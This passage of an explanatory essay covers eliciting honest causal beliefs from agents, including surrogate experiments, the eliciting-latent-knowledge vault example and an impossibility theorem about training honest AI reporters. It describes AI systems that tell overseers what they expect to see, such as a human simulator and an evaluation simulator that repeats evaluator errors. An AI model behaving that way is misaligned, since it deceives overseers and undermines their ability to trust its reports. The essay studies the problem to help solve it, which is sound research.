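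Such a derivation can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were more common in people who died of heart disease. Later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths. This can happen if the drug has a harmful direct effect on survival, if a hidden cause contributes to both the irregular heartbeats and the deaths, or if the drug improves the heartbeat of some patients and affects the survival of others.

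The agency can ask the expert whether the vaccine works only through antibodies, but it can't score the answer without the five-year results, which it doesn't have. An expert without a stake in the vaccine has no reason to lie, but also no financial reason to think hard about the question.

### Setting a different variable

In other cases nobody can carry out the intervention. *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) uses the example of cholesterol and heart disease. A researcher can't set a person's cholesterol level directly, but can randomise the person's diet. Suppose diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, and no hidden cause affects both cholesterol and heart disease. Then the rate of heart disease among people whose cholesterol is low on a randomly assigned diet equals the rate that would follow from setting everybody's cholesterol low.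 Randomisation removes the influence of whatever usually determines people's diets.

A designer can use this to ask about cholesterol indirectly. Suppose an agent says that a person on diet A has a 0.4 chance of low cholesterol and a 0.36 chance of both low cholesterol and a healthy heart. The designer can score both predictions after a trial of the diet. Dividing 0.36 by 0.4 gives a 0.9 chance of a healthy heart if somebody could set cholesterol low.

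Bareinboim and Pearl note that, under these assumptions, the result is the same whichever diet the researcher assigns. The designer can therefore check the agent's beliefs about the structure using only scored forecasts. If the agent gives diet B a 0.7 chance of low cholesterol and a 0.56 chance of both good results, the same division yields 0.8. The agent must then believe something the assumed structure rules out, for example that diet also affects the heart directly. If both diets yield 0.9, the agent may hold the assumed structure, though a different one could produce the same numbers by coincidence.

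### Combinations of interventions

A designer may be willing to test two drugs separately but not together. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) proves that the joint effect can be calculated from single interventions and ordinary observations if each action, together with the hidden cause it shares with the outcome, contributes a separate amount to the outcome and these amounts add up. For example, suppose nobody normally takes either drug, and an agent predicts that a patient has a 0.3 chance of recovery with neither drug, 0.5 with only the first and 0.6 with only the second. Under this assumption, the drugs add 0.2 and 0.3, so the chance with both is 0.8.

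Without such an assumption, the derivation can fail, as it did for Eberhardt's models with hidden coins. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (2020) gives a simpler pair of models. In one, recovery requires both treatments, while in the other, the second treatment alone is enough. An experiment can distinguish the models only by giving the second treatment without the first.

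Designers often refuse to test a combination because they fear its parts interact. An agent that shares this fear could honestly report 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 while believing that the two drugs together would kill the patient. Skipping the test then depends on assuming that the parts do not interact, which is what the designer doubts.

### Outcomes that the designer cannot see

A designer may carry out an intervention and still not know what it did. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system may have had to work out that somebody will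 tamper with the camera, and its owners would like it to tell them so.

An ordinary score makes matters worse here because the owners can compare the system's report only with what they see. Even if the score is strictly proper, the system maximises its expected score by reporting the probability that the diamond will look safe instead of the probability that it will be safe. Suppose the system believes that a plan has a 0.1 chance of keeping the diamond safe but a 0.95 chance of making it look safe. If the owners use the quadratic score and treat the video as the truth, an honest report of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.23, while a report of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95.

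The owners could instead train the system on easy cases in which they are sure what happened, and hope that it then answers hard questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that this training might produce. The *direct translator* reports what it has worked out about the vault in terms that people understand. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in every training case, so they get identical scores. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people.

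### A formal version of the problem

Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formalise this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal models with added variables for the agent's decisions and for the utilities that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding. Interventions represent changes in the environment. An agent is *robustly capable* if it adopts an optimal policy after every such change.

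Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, then a question, and gives an answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it. The developers can therefore reward correct answers about temperature directly, but the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. If the reporter learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind, a capable one stops repeating that reading and infers the wind from its other information. (This assumes that the developers check its answers against another weather station.)

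A *training strategy* consists of a reward based on variables the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns the initial agent into a trained one. A solution must produce a robustly capable agent that honestly answers questions, including those about variables the developers can't observe.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own causal model and observations. In another of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, the referee's call is honest but not truthful. A second referee wrongly suspects that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so ignores a correct report and makes a false call. This call is also honest but not truthful.

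The two properties coincide when an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the answer. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents that adapt well to changes, so it requires the same assumptions. Under these conditions, developers who can always tell which answers are correct can reward honesty by rewarding correct answers.

### The impossibility theorem

An agent that wants a good evaluation may still do best by being honest if the evaluator's mistakes are random. But if the mistakes are predictable during training, every robustly capable agent will repeat them, because it is rewarded for agreeing with the evaluator. Suppose an engineer labels computer programs as correct or faulty but always misses a certain kind of bug. An agent that has learned this will call programs with that bug correct, even though it knows they are faulty.

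The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. It assumes that the evaluator would be wrong in some other environment, and that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in the training environments, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. The theorem concludes that training may then produce an *evaluation simulator* instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider most likely.

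The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer according to an accurate model of the world with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same answers achieve both goals. A capable agent with the second goal therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent strategy can't exclude it. This agent will repeat the evaluator's mistakes once the evaluator starts making them.

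In the weather example, suppose the developers judge sunshine by temperature, and all the warm days in training are sunny. Then somebody puts a heater next to the thermometer. The reporter knows about the heater and infers from heavy rainfall that the sky was overcast, but the developers know only that the thermometer shows a high temperature. An honest reporter says it was overcast, while an evaluation simulator says it was sunny, and nothing in their training records distinguishes the two.

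The broader conclusion in the paper's abstract is that no training strategy based on feedback and behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem supports this only for indifferent strategies. Two agents that behave identically in training need not be equally likely to result from it. For example, the algorithm might tend to find simpler agents, and honest ones might be simpler. Christiano and colleagues argue that the ways they examined of favouring the direct translator are not enough, which is a weaker claim than that no way could work.

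### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a bad result is possible, not that it is likely. An indifferent strategy might produce an honest agent nearly every time, though its developers couldn't be certain in advance that it would. The theorem doesn't apply if the evaluator would be right in every environment, and better measurements might make that true for a narrow range of questions.

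It also does not exclude methods that look inside the agent. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator must compute different things, since they answer differently in some environments. Researchers who could tell which computation an agent performs could reject the simulator before it gave a false answer. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training, but they offer no solution, and a method that gave wrong results about the agent's internals would be another fallible evaluator.

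The theorem covers questions about the values of variables, including their values after an intervention, because the setting treats changes in the environment as interventions. It doesn't cover questions about the causal graph itself. It also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both.

### Paying an agent and training one

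Friedl and colleagues point out that a scoring rule applies to a full set of probabilities, whereas their agent asserts only the answer it considers most likely. They cite Claudio Heinrich's proof that no scoring rule can elicit the most likely value of a continuous quantity. But if there are only a few possible answers, a fixed reward for the correct one is enough, as their own referee example shows.

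More importantly, someone who pays for a forecast assumes that the agent already has beliefs and wants the payment, and sets the payments so that honesty earns the most. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but the auctioneer must hand it over to the winner. By contrast, developers who train an agent are trying to shape what it wants, so that it will still answer honestly when nobody will reward it.

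Training can also change the beliefs that the designer wants to measure. The agent that wrongly believes exercise causes good sleep reports its belief of 0.8 when offered a single payment. If the designer instead trains it on thousands of scored trials, its forecasts will move towards the true value of 0.5. The designer then gets better forecasts but does not learn what the agent originally believed.

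The theorem therefore doesn't undermine a one-off payment for a forecast that the designer can test, even if the agent is an AI system, provided that the agent wants the payment and can't influence the test. If nobody can test an effect, payment fails because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one answer to another. Training on other questions will still lead the agent to give some answer about such an effect, but good performance on those questions doesn't show whether that answer is honest.
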